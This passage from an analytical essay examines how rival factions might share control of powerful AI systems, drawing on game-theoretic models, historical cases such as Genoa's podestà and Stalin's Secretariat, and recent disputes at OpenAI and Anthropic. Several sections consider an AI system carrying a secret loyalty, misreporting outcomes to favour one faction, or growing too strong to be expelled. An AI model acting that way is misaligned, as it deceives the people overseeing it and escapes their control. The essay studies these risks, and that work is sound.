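Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack and the defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. In one example the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, and a single system wins almost every time. In another, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. Someone who expects lags of months but attacks and defences of days should therefore expect one winner, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative probabilities for that case give a chance of at least 92%.

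Cybersecurity research gives some support to the idea that attacks are quicker than defences, at least when neither side has invested much. If a network has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has a 1% chance of having repaired the flaw that the attacker uses. If the defender can find and repair 95 of them, its chance rises to 95%. Tools that find flaws automatically might therefore help the defender most, as long as it uses them first.

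A leader that could attack its rival must still decide whether the attack is worth the risk. Suppose it values victory at 100 and leaving its rival alone at 50. If it values a failed attack at 40, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 17%. If severe retaliation would lower that value to −50, the chance would have to be above 67%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour making failure worse for the attacker, among other measures, and human institutions know how to do this.

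Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also conclude that a system will be less likely to attack if it isn't sure that it is ahead, or if it has to beat several rivals at once. The first finding seems to contradict Fearon, who treats secrecy about strength as a cause of war, but unlike him, they assume that the systems cannot bargain. Openness helps rivals find terms that both will accept if they can make agreements and keep them, but otherwise the leader mainly learns from it that attacking is safe. An AI company that publishes its best test results could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on whether rivals can make and keep agreements.

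Accelerating progress may matter more than the model implies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two projects six months apart, each of which needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. Under the simple condition, this acceleration has no effect, because an attack either works or doesn't, whatever the two sides' relative capabilities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the result might differ in a model with probabilities of victory. I expect such a model would favour the leader, since a much more capable system can presumably attack faster and break stronger defences.

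### Sharing one system

The commitment problem arises because people can change their minds. Two factions that build a single AI system together might avoid this problem by writing their bargain into the system, which would carry it out whichever faction became stronger. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, examines the form such a bargain would take when the factions disagree about facts as well as goals.

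In the model, two players choose a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. Each knows what the other believes but doesn't want to change its own beliefs because of it. They look for a policy that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other.

Critch proves that giving each player's interests a fixed weight, such as a half, is generally not good enough when the players' beliefs differ. The machine must judge what is good for each player by that player's own beliefs, and shift priority over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Each player's new weight is proportional to their old weight multiplied by the probability the player gave to what happened.

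Suppose a government and a company start with equal weights. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that the system will detect a serious accident within a year, and the company thinks there is a 20% chance. If the system detects one, the government's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the company's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the system detects none within the year, the government's weight is 0.2 and the company's is 0.8.

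Both sides accept this in advance because each expects to win the bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet.

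This result is a problem for factions that want to keep a balance, because an arrangement they both freely chose can end close to rule by one of them. If the government wins three bets like the one about the accident, its weight rises to about 0.985. Even a weight of 0.8 can give one side everything in a particular decision. At that weight, Alice would get the whole cake, since giving it all to her scores 0.8 × 30 = 24 and halving it scores 20.

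The loser will then want to get out of the deal. It agreed to the bet when it expected to win, but now it would do better to retrain the system or shut it down. The system solves the commitment problem only if neither faction can retrain it or shut it down alone, so the factions still need to divide control of the weights and the computers. They would also have to trust the system to keep to a deal that had become very unequal.

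Critch lists several other gaps. A policy that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal, so the players need a further rule to ensure that each does better than it would without an agreement. Players may exaggerate how well they could do alone or misreport their beliefs. One player may also know things the other doesn't. For example, a company that has seen secret test results would win most of its bets with a government that hasn't, so the government would be wise to ask for the results before agreeing to any bets.

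A different approach is to design the system so that people alive today have no motive to fight over it, which was one of Yudkowsky's aims in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that the system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and then act on whatever those wishes had in common. The programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

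Yudkowsky asks people to imagine advising enemies, such as terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt their opponents' values would be useless, because they wouldn't listen. The only advice they might accept is advice that applies equally to both sides, such as to allow for their own errors and to include everyone. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the same advice himself.

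In Tullock's contest, Yudkowsky is trying to shrink the prize. If it makes little difference who builds the system, so that winning is worth 9 instead of 90, three equal factions spend 2 each instead of 20. Critch's approach leaves the prize as it is and is meant to make a bargain over it more attractive. It also lets a faction that could do well alone demand a larger share, whereas Yudkowsky's proposal gives powerful and weak factions equal weight. Equal weight is fairer, but it gives a head of state who expects to win little reason to agree.

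Yudkowsky recognises part of this difficulty. He leaves aside projects run by people who simply want to rule the world, and he says he doesn't know whether the remaining cautious ones would have anything to fight over. Whoever writes the first version must also decide what counts as a person's wishes, and different definitions might lead to different futures. A later account he helped edit, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the proposal as one for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. Until someone has that confidence, factions will compete over systems that follow much simpler instructions, and it matters a great deal who gives those instructions.

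### What the models leave out

All of these calculations depend on the factions knowing whom each system serves. In the earlier example, the staff, the government and the company's leaders have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. If the AI systems that give the staff their strength are secretly loyal to the leaders, the leaders actually have a strength of 8 against the government's 4. They can already rule alone, while the staff and the government believe they are protected. Critch's bargain has the same weakness, because it requires both players to know the policy the machine will follow.

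Mistakes about strength can cause either a fight or a misplaced alliance. In the ten-period example, suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning today. Each expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 6.5 from fighting, and no division of 10 can give both that much. Fearon's account allows for such disagreements when they come from private information. As Powell explains, a side that is unsure of its rival's strength has to choose between a generous offer, which is more likely to keep the peace, and a smaller one that the rival may reject. But AI companies may also be wrong about their own systems, and then neither side has the correct information to reveal.

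In the coalition model, a government with a true strength of 4 might believe that its AI systems had raised its strength to 6. It would help the leaders expel the staff, expecting to expel the leaders afterwards. The leaders would agree, and would then expel the government.

In most of these models, the AI system is either the prize or a source of strength for its owner. Suppose it is instead a fourth player with a strength of 10 and goals of its own, like the intelligence agency. The three human factions have a combined strength of 12, so together they can expel it until its strength passes 12. They may lose that ability well before then if much of their strength comes from the system itself.

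Critch assumes that researchers can already adequately align a machine with a single person or group. If they can't, a shared system could favour one faction while appearing to honour the bargain. The factions may even rely on the system to tell them which of their predictions came true, and a system with its own goals could report whatever gave priority to the faction it could most easily use for those goals.

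## Whether a division of control can hold: the historical record

Rival groups have often competed for an office, an army or a company that could decide who ruled. They made mistakes that the factions in the formal models don't make, yet some of their arrangements lasted for generations. In each case below, several factions wanted to control the same institution, or at least to keep their rivals from controlling it.

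| Instrument | Who could dismiss it | Could rivals divide it? | How long the balance lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genoa's podestà, a governor hired from outside | The city, which hired him for a year at a time | No, one man held the office | 145 years (1194–1339) | Clans and newer factions that had kept their own arms |
| Rome's Praetorian Guard, the emperor's household troops | Anyone with a bigger army | Rarely, because the men gained more by acting together | It never settled, though the Guard lasted over 300 years | Constantine abolished the Guard in 312 |
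| The slave soldiers who ruled Egypt | Other slave soldiers | Yes, among their commanders | 267 years of rule, with frequent coups | The Ottoman conquest of 1517 |
| The Secretariat of the Soviet Communist Party | The party's Central Committee, on paper | Three men shared the work, but one was in charge | About six years (1922–1928) | Stalin defeated his rivals one after another |
| The East India Company | Parliament, which renewed its charter | Yes, ministers and directors shared control from 1784 | 74 years (1784–1858) | A rebellion that began among the Company's own soldiers |

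### Genoa's hired outsider

Genoa in 1100 had no ruler. Its two leading clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, could each raise ships and soldiers, and neither could safely attack the other. In *Building a State*, the economic historian Avner Greif argues that this mutual deterrence kept the peace for half a century but also kept Genoa poorer than it could have been. Genoese merchants needed privileges in foreign ports, such as lower customs duties, which the city could win only if the clans combined their forces. But each new privilege made Genoa more valuable to whoever might seize it, so both clans would have had to spend more on defence.

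Nearby Pisa had at most 60% of Genoa's population, yet by 1154 it had trading privileges from Byzantium to Spain. A single clan, the Visconti, dominated Pisa and could enrich the city without strengthening a rival. Factions that share an AI system might hold back from improving it, as Genoa's rival clans held back from enriching their city. A government and a company that distrust each other could both prefer a weaker system, because a stronger one would be more worth seizing.

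In 1154, the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to bring the Italian cities back under his control. The two clans served together in Genoa's government for the first time in 49 years, and the city soon won privileges in all the main Mediterranean trading centres. Ten years later, a civil war in Germany removed the threat, and that same year the clans started fighting each other over a city that was now much richer. American politicians and AI companies that cooperate because they fear China could find themselves in a similar position if that fear went away.

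The fighting continued on and off until 1194, when another emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to help and threatened to set up a rival government. As a way out, the emperor's agent proposed that the city be governed by a podestà, a non-Genoese who commanded the troops, judged disputes and ran the administration, usually for one year. The first podestà died during the Sicilian campaign, and the Genoese chose his successor themselves, despite the emperor's objections.

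Greif argues that the podestà kept the peace because he was weaker than either clan but strong enough to decide a fight between them. Some historians have treated him as a professional administrator whom both clans found useful, while others have stressed the soldiers he brought with him. Greif finds both explanations incomplete, because the clans would not have fought before the podestà came if the benefits of cooperation had been enough, and the podestà could have made himself dictator if he had been strong enough to overpower them.

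Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has a strength of 3. A clan that attacks the other faces a combined strength of 13 and will probably lose. The podestà can't take the city for himself, because either clan could defeat him.

The podestà could still sell his help to the attacking clan, which might promise him a fortune. But once that clan ruled Genoa, it would pay him no more than it would cost to fight him, and fighting a man with a strength of 3 would cost little. If he could expect only 5 from the winner and his salary was 20, he would do better to keep his job. With a strength of 9, he might extract 40 from the winner, and the salary would no longer keep him neutral. The clan under attack also had to fight, because the podestà would not take on the attacker without its help.

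The city's rules supported these incentives. A council with members from each district chose the podestà, and Genoa paid him generously. He and his close relatives could not marry Genoese, buy property, trade in the city or even socialise with its people. Each clan dominated its own part of Genoa, so he moved his residence between quarters. At the end of his term, he had to stay for 15 days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breaches. He then had to stay away for several years. Many other Italian cities hired podestàs, so a good reputation could get him another post.

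Genoa did very well under this system. Its long-distance trade, which had grown by about 3% a year between 1160 and 1191, grew by at least 6% a year from then until 1214. Its population rose by 230% between 1200 and 1300, compared with about 50% in Venice, its main rival. Other things also changed in those years, so this growth can't all be credited to the podestà. The main evidence that his force was the right size is that the clans stayed mostly at peace and no podestà ever tried to take over.

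The clans kept their towers, armed followers and feuds throughout. A podestà had no reason to disarm them, because his job depended on their rivalry. Meanwhile, trade kept raising the value of controlling the city. Suppose a clan has one chance in four of seizing Genoa and loses 30 if it fails. If control is worth 60, the clan loses 7.5 on average by trying (0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 30). If control is worth 100, it gains 2.5 on average.

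The system also needed clans of similar strength. If one clan had a strength of 15 and the other 10, the podestà's 3 would not have been enough to stop an attack. As Genoa grew, families outside the old clans became rich and organised armed factions of their own, which made the balance harder to maintain. The system collapsed in 1339, and the city had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next 200 years.

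Genoa's creditors did manage to protect themselves during those two centuries. The city had borrowed heavily from its wealthier families and could not repay them after losing a war with Venice in 1381. It gave them control of some of its taxes instead, and they formed the Bank of San Giorgio to manage these together. Machiavelli observed in the sixteenth century that whoever seized Genoa had to respect the bank's rights, because the bank had arms, money and influence. Its members never stopped the factions from fighting over the city, but they were strong enough to deter any winner from robbing them.

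Hiring an outsider was not enough alone. Pisa also had a podestà from 1190, but the first one served the emperor, and by 1199 the Visconti had taken control of the office. According to Greif, the Pisans did not set up their version to balance rival clans.

### Soldiers recruited for loyalty

Genoa kept its podestà weaker than the clans he policed. Roman emperors, by contrast, kept the Praetorian Guard, several thousand well-paid soldiers, in a capital with few other troops. Augustus, the first emperor, created the Guard to protect himself. In AD 41, guardsmen helped murder his great-grandson Caligula, and the Guard then put Caligula's uncle Claudius on the throne. Claudius rewarded the soldiers with a large payment.

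In March 193, guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months and had tried to restore discipline. Two senators then bid against each other at the Guard's camp for its support. According to Cassius Dio, a historian who was a senator at the time, the offers had reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier when Didius Julianus raised his by 5,000 at once. Julianus also warned the soldiers that the other bidder, Pertinax's father-in-law, might avenge the murder. The soldiers had to consider both how much each bidder would pay and whether he would punish them once he was emperor.

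Julianus ruled for 66 days. The Guard could make an emperor in Rome, but it couldn't defend him against the much larger armies on the frontiers. Septimius Severus, who commanded troops on the Danube, marched on the city, and the Senate condemned Julianus to death. Severus then ordered the guardsmen to parade without their weapons, surrounded them with his own soldiers and dismissed them all. He filled the Guard with men from his own legions, who owed their places to him. That protected Severus, but guardsmen killed several later emperors.

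From the ninth century, Muslim rulers tried to secure their soldiers' loyalty by buying large numbers of boys and young men from non-Muslim lands, converting them to Islam and training them for war. These slave soldiers, or mamluks, arrived without local relatives or land, so a ruler could expect them to depend on him completely. But in 861, Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil, and over the next nine years four more caliphs reigned while the soldiers fought over the throne.

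In Egypt, the slave soldiers eventually took power. Sultan al-Salih had bought and trained a large force of them, and after his death his son Turanshah began to give the soldiers' posts to his own followers. The soldiers killed Turanshah in 1250 and made one of their commanders sultan. They had served the father well, so the training seems to have worked, but their loyalty did not pass to his heir. An AI system that was reliably loyal to one chief executive might cause the same trouble for his or her successor.

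The mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517 and kept buying young slaves to replace themselves. As a group they were secure, but the sultans were not, because any commander with enough supporters could hope to take the throne. Baybars, one of the most successful sultans, gained it in 1260 by helping to murder his predecessor. In a paper on land rights in Egypt, the political scientist Lisa Blaydes writes that the mamluks held most of the farmland collectively and gave individual soldiers temporary grants that the state could take back. This made it harder for a commander to build an independent base but gave him another reason to want control of the state.

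Stories about murdered sultans don't show whether slave soldiers generally made rulers less secure. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compare how long monarchs stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but over the following centuries Christian kings came to rule longer than Muslim sultans.

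They attribute the difference partly to how rulers raised armies. A European king depended on landholders to provide troops, so he had to bargain with them and accept limits on his power. A sultan with an army of imported slaves had less need to bargain with the local elite. This made him more powerful at home but gave other groups less of a stake in his survival.

The comparison is a useful warning for any leader who hopes to become safe by replacing independent people with loyal ones. But it shows only an association, and the two regions differed in other ways, including their rules of inheritance. It also measures only the security of rulers, which is one part of a balance of power. A short reign may mean that other groups could resist the ruler, or just that one general replaced another.

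### How office work decided the Soviet succession

In April 1922, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party made Joseph Stalin its General Secretary. Pravda's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922) announced this in a few lines, then listed the hours when members could see him, noon to three o'clock on Tuesdays, Fridays and Saturdays. Boris Souvarine, a French communist who later wrote a biography of Stalin, recalled that earlier party secretaries had handled mail, filed documents and sent out circulars without encroaching on the committee's authority.

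The office also decided where party officials worked. *The Origins of the Stalinist Bureaucracy* (Podsheldolkin, 1991) uses closed party archives to trace how the job grew during Stalin's first 18 months. The Secretariat sent instructors to supervise local branches, who investigated more than two thirds of the regional organisations in 1922. The Secretariat also received regular reports from the provinces, some secret. Its instructions began "The Central Committee decided", though its staff usually drafted them without consulting the committee's members.

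Between the summer of 1922 and the autumn of 1923, 191 people served as secretaries of provincial party committees. Local members elected 97 of them, and the centre recommended or directly appointed the other 94. Even the secretary of a local cell earned at least 30 roubles a month, over four times the average wage, and senior officials also received free housing and extra food. An official who lost the centre's approval could lose this pay and these benefits.

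*Stalin as General Secretary* (James Harris, 2009) summarises the usual account of how these appointments brought Stalin to power. In this account, Stalin appointed provincial secretaries and kept them in their jobs, and they voted for him at party congresses. His supporters could then remove his rivals, which left him free to appoint more supporters.

Vladimir Lenin, the party's leader, saw the danger within a year. In notes he dictated around the end of 1922, Lenin called Stalin "too rude" and asked his comrades to find a way to replace him as General Secretary. But Lenin was gravely ill and died in January 1924. By the time the Central Committee heard the notes that May, Stalin had allied with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army. The three men sidetracked Lenin's request, as Lewis Siegelbaum recounts in *Lenin's Succession*.

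Trotsky lost his main military post in January 1925. Zinoviev and Kamenev were criticising Stalin by the end of that year, and he defeated them in 1926. In 1928 he turned on Nikolai Bukharin, another former ally. Acemoglu and colleagues' coalition model suggests that weak partners should refuse to help expel a third member if they are likely to be next. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped anyway, probably because they thought Trotsky was stronger than Stalin. Trotsky was famous, spoke brilliantly and commanded an army. Stalin ran the Secretariat, which Siegelbaum notes was not especially prestigious. At the end of 1925, Kamenev admitted that the Secretariat was deciding the party's policies.

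Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, doubts that Stalin packed the party with personal followers. The party had 20,000 members in February 1917 and more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s. The Secretariat could barely keep up and, according to one of its own records, assigned officials "completely blindly". Harris finds very little evidence in the archives that it chose people for their loyalty to Stalin.

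He thinks the provincial secretaries had their own reasons to side with Stalin. In 1923, Trotsky called for members to elect every party committee and for an end to appointments from above. The provinces were short of capable officials, and quarrels often brought local government to a halt, so many secretaries expected elections to make things worse. Trotsky's proposal would also have put their jobs at risk. On this account, they backed Stalin because he defended the system that employed them, whether or not they liked him.

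The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Podsheldolkin's figures show that the centre placed about half the provincial secretaries, but not how it chose them. Appointments could have helped Stalin by creating thousands of officials who stood to lose from open elections, even if his office knew almost nothing about the people it appointed.

The Central Committee still had the formal power to dismiss Stalin. The historian E. A. Rees mentions a second-hand account that some delegates to the party congress of 1934 discussed replacing him as General Secretary. If they did, nothing came of it. The power to dismiss him probably mattered most in 1922 and 1923, when few people thought it was worth using.

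### The East India Company, Parliament and the Crown

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter to trade in Asia. By the late eighteenth century it was collecting taxes, running courts and minting coins in India. In a Bloomberg column comparing the Company to today's AI companies, Gautam Mukunda writes that its army grew to about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. The soldiers swore loyalty to the Company rather than to the Crown.

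Parliament could in principle change or end the Company's privileges, but many members had a stake in its success. According to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s held Company shares or received payments from the Company. Parliament first gained real influence when the Company ran short of money. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million, and in return created a governor-general for British India and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence.

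Ten years later, the politician Charles James Fox proposed to put the Company's government under seven commissioners named in his bill. They would also have controlled its appointments in India, which were worth a great deal to ambitious families in Britain. Critics accused Fox of trying to give his own party patronage that it would keep even after losing an election. The Commons passed the bill, but King George III let the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government.

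An act of 1784 divided control instead. A board of ministers supervised policy in India, while the Company's directors kept control of its trade and most of its appointments. The Crown and the directors could each recall the governor-general, and in 1844 the directors recalled Lord Ellenborough against the ministers' wishes. The compromise lasted partly because neither side gained the power over appointments that had made Fox's bill so alarming.

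Parliament also had regular opportunities to reduce the Company's power, because it renewed the charter for about 20 years at a time. In 1813 it ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 it stopped the Company from trading. The Company then governed India as a kind of contractor for the British state. In 1857, many of its Indian soldiers in Bengal rebelled, and the revolt spread across northern India. The British government suppressed the revolt and took over the Company's territory and army in 1858.

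None of this gave Indians a share of power. The Company raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which Mukunda says killed at least 1 million people and perhaps as many as 10 million. Control was later divided between British ministers and British shareholders, who restrained one another, but the people they governed had no way to restrain either.

### What carries over to AI

Control of an AI system's training resembles control of appointments in the Soviet case. Much of the work is repetitive and technical, so a head of state or a board member may leave it to others. Each decision may also look too small to fight over, as a single provincial appointment did. By the time rivals notice a pattern in the decisions, the system may already be helping to train its successor.

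Harris' objection is relevant here too. Training that rewarded a system for deferring to the company's current management might unintentionally lead it to favour that management in a dispute, even if the chief executive had planted no secret loyalty. An audit that looked only for deliberate tampering would probably miss this.

The comparison is weaker on precision and speed. The Secretariat had to place officials one at a time, and each could turn against it later, whereas a developer can change every copy of a model in a single update. But the Secretariat knew roughly what an official wanted, which was to keep a good job. Developers have less reason to be confident about a new AI system's goals.

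Genoa's podestà is the closest parallel to a neutral AI system shared by several factions, and the rules that governed him suggest some practical measures. The factions could bring in a system from outside, replace it on a fixed date and let auditors examine its record before anyone used it again. They could also bar their staff from dealing with it privately. A company that supplied the system would have some of the podestà's motives, such as wanting to be paid and to win contracts elsewhere.

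Greif's podestà stayed neutral because he was too weak to rule and could not force a clan to pay a large bribe it had promised. An AI system that could run an army or a national economy would not be that weak. Factions might get closer to the Genoese arrangement by giving the neutral system a narrow role, such as holding one of three keys needed to start a training run. The system could then stop any one faction from acting alone, but could not act alone itself. This would work only if the system could not use its intelligence to obtain the other keys.

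The Genoese also understood the interests of the man they hired, who wanted his salary, his reputation and a safe journey home. These may not motivate an AI system, which could also have a secret loyalty to one of the factions.

The Guard and the slave soldiers differ from AI systems in two ways that affect the argument most. The first is that AI systems can be copied. Severus could remove the old Guard by sending its members away from Rome, because each man could be in only one place. A government that orders a company to hand over its model can't be sure that no copy remains. But copying could also help keep a balance, since several factions can have the same model, while Genoa could not give each clan its own podestà.

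The second difference, which Ball and Forethought stress, is that every soldier can refuse an order. Julianus had to offer money to every member of the Guard, and the East India Company fell because thousands of its soldiers turned on it. Refusal has not always protected the public, though. The guardsmen who killed Pertinax were resisting discipline, and their independence made the sale of the throne possible. AI systems that reliably obeyed their owner would remove both the danger of such a sale and the possibility that a tyrant's forces would desert him.

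AI systems that did not reliably obey would be more like the mamluks. Al-Salih chose his soldiers because they had no outside loyalties, and they were useful to him for years. But they developed interests of their own as a group, and his son had no force strong enough to remove them. The parallel is closest if a government gives AI systems control of most of its weapons before it has another way to defend itself. It is weak evidence about whether AI systems would want to rule, since the mamluks had ordinary human reasons to want power and to fear losing their posts.

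A modern government is in a stronger position against an AI company than Parliament was against the East India Company. The Company's army was on the other side of the world, and a letter could take half a year to arrive. American courts and police can reach an American AI company's executives and many of its data centres. But Parliament had almost a century between the Company's acquisition of Bengal's taxes in 1765 and the final takeover in 1858, and it learned from a financial crisis, a failed bill and several charter renewals. Genoa's clans fought intermittently for 30 years before they accepted a podestà. Factions competing over a fast-improving AI system may not have time to try one arrangement, watch it fail and agree on another.

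### The limits of historical analogy

Writers remember the Praetorian Guard's sale of the Roman throne because it was so extraordinary. The Guard existed for more than 300 years, and in most of those years it didn't kill an emperor. Examples of soldiers betraying their masters are easy to find, but they don't show how often such betrayals happen.

Suppose factions shared control of something powerful in 100 cases, and 10 of those ended in disaster. If historians wrote about 9 of the 10 disasters but only 9 of the other 90 cases, a reader who relied on their histories would think that half of such arrangements end in disaster, when only 10% do. The record can also make shared control look too durable, because institutions that last for a century leave more records than those that collapse in a month.

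Venice's patricians monopolised the government but stopped any one of their number from dominating the rest. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) examines how they did this. They used short terms of office, complicated elections and oaths, and they gave members of the elite reasons to monitor one another. Genoa became more stable only in 1528, when it adopted an aristocratic republic like the Venetian one. Venice's history supports the view that an elite can restrain its own members for a long time, though people outside the elite had little say in either city.

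Writers on AI use historical cases to support claims of different strength. Mukunda makes fairly modest use of the East India Company, arguing that a company can acquire the powers of a state and that governments should limit the AI industry while they still can. One example is enough to prove that a company can acquire such powers, but not that today's AI companies are likely to do so. The Company's long decline after 1784 could equally be evidence that governments regain control.

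Scott Alexander's comparison with the European conquest of North America goes further, because he expects governments to invite AI systems into their disputes much as Native American nations invited Europeans into theirs. Other writers cite Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each, usually to argue that a small group with better technology and planning can defeat a much larger society. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and Pizarro arrived as an Inca civil war was ending and after disease had probably already weakened the empire. These cases are better evidence that outsiders can exploit existing divisions than that superior intelligence is enough to win.

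To estimate how often shared control fails, a historian would need to list all such arrangements, including the uneventful ones, before looking at how each ended. Blaydes and Chaney come closest because they compare monarchs' reigns across whole regions instead of choosing the most dramatic ones. However, every ruler in their data depended on human soldiers, so their findings may not apply to control of an AI system.

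## Who has been able to steer leading AI systems since 2023

The struggles over AI companies since 2023 are closer precedents than anything in Genoa or Rome, although none of the AI systems involved could run an army or an economy. They show which means of influence worked when factions wanted different things.

### OpenAI's staff overrule its board

In 2023, a non-profit board had full legal control of OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to the charity's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company.

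Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

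OpenAI's board kept its legal authority throughout and appointed two interim chief executives in three days, but it couldn't make anyone work for them. An employee who resigns alone usually gives up a salary and shares and changes nothing. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of that cost and let the team move almost intact. The staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

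The staff therefore had a real veto, but they used it to protect the chief executive from the board, whose job was to supervise him. Staff who can refuse to work can restrain whoever they oppose.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments before allowing the change. But almost the same people sat on both boards at first, so the foundation had little of what Madison called a will of its own. The failure of the last attempt to dismiss a popular chief executive may also deter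 directors from trying again.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

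Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not foreseen the surveillance AI would make possible. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either cut it off as a danger to national security, by designating it a supply chain risk, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

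Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

Anthropic had less control than the dispute over it suggests. Once it had delivered a model to the military, it couldn't see what users asked, change the model or switch it off. The two limits existed only in a contract, so they depended on the department honoring it.

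The government's power to stop buying was also fairly weak, because Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The ban on dealings with military contractors was a far greater threat. Anthropic estimated that the ban and the other measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and the government did not rebut that estimate in court.

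The department had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

| | Designation under defence procurement law (Title 10) | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
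| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force; Anthropic wants the full court to rehear the case |

Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to order other companies to boycott Anthropic. An email that one of Hegseth's officials sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation counted against the department. It discussed a new contract and said "we are very close here". Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

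The appeals court majority saw the same dispute as a disagreement over a contract term and found no link to the company's public advocacy. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied partly on an episode in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Anthropic later fixed the problem, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

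Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority's reasoning matters for any plan to replace soldiers who would refuse illegal orders with AI systems that would also refuse them. Developers can build in such refusals only through training, and a model that can refuse may do so at the wrong moment. The department asked only for lawful uses, so a model that refused only unlawful orders would meet its demand. But nobody can yet guarantee that a model will correctly judge which orders are lawful. Under this ruling, the government could treat a safeguard against a coup as a reason to exclude the supplier.

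Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. The government's side also has democratic force, because voters elected the president and not Amodei. Anthropic answers that the two limits covered uses that could weaken voters' control over the government.

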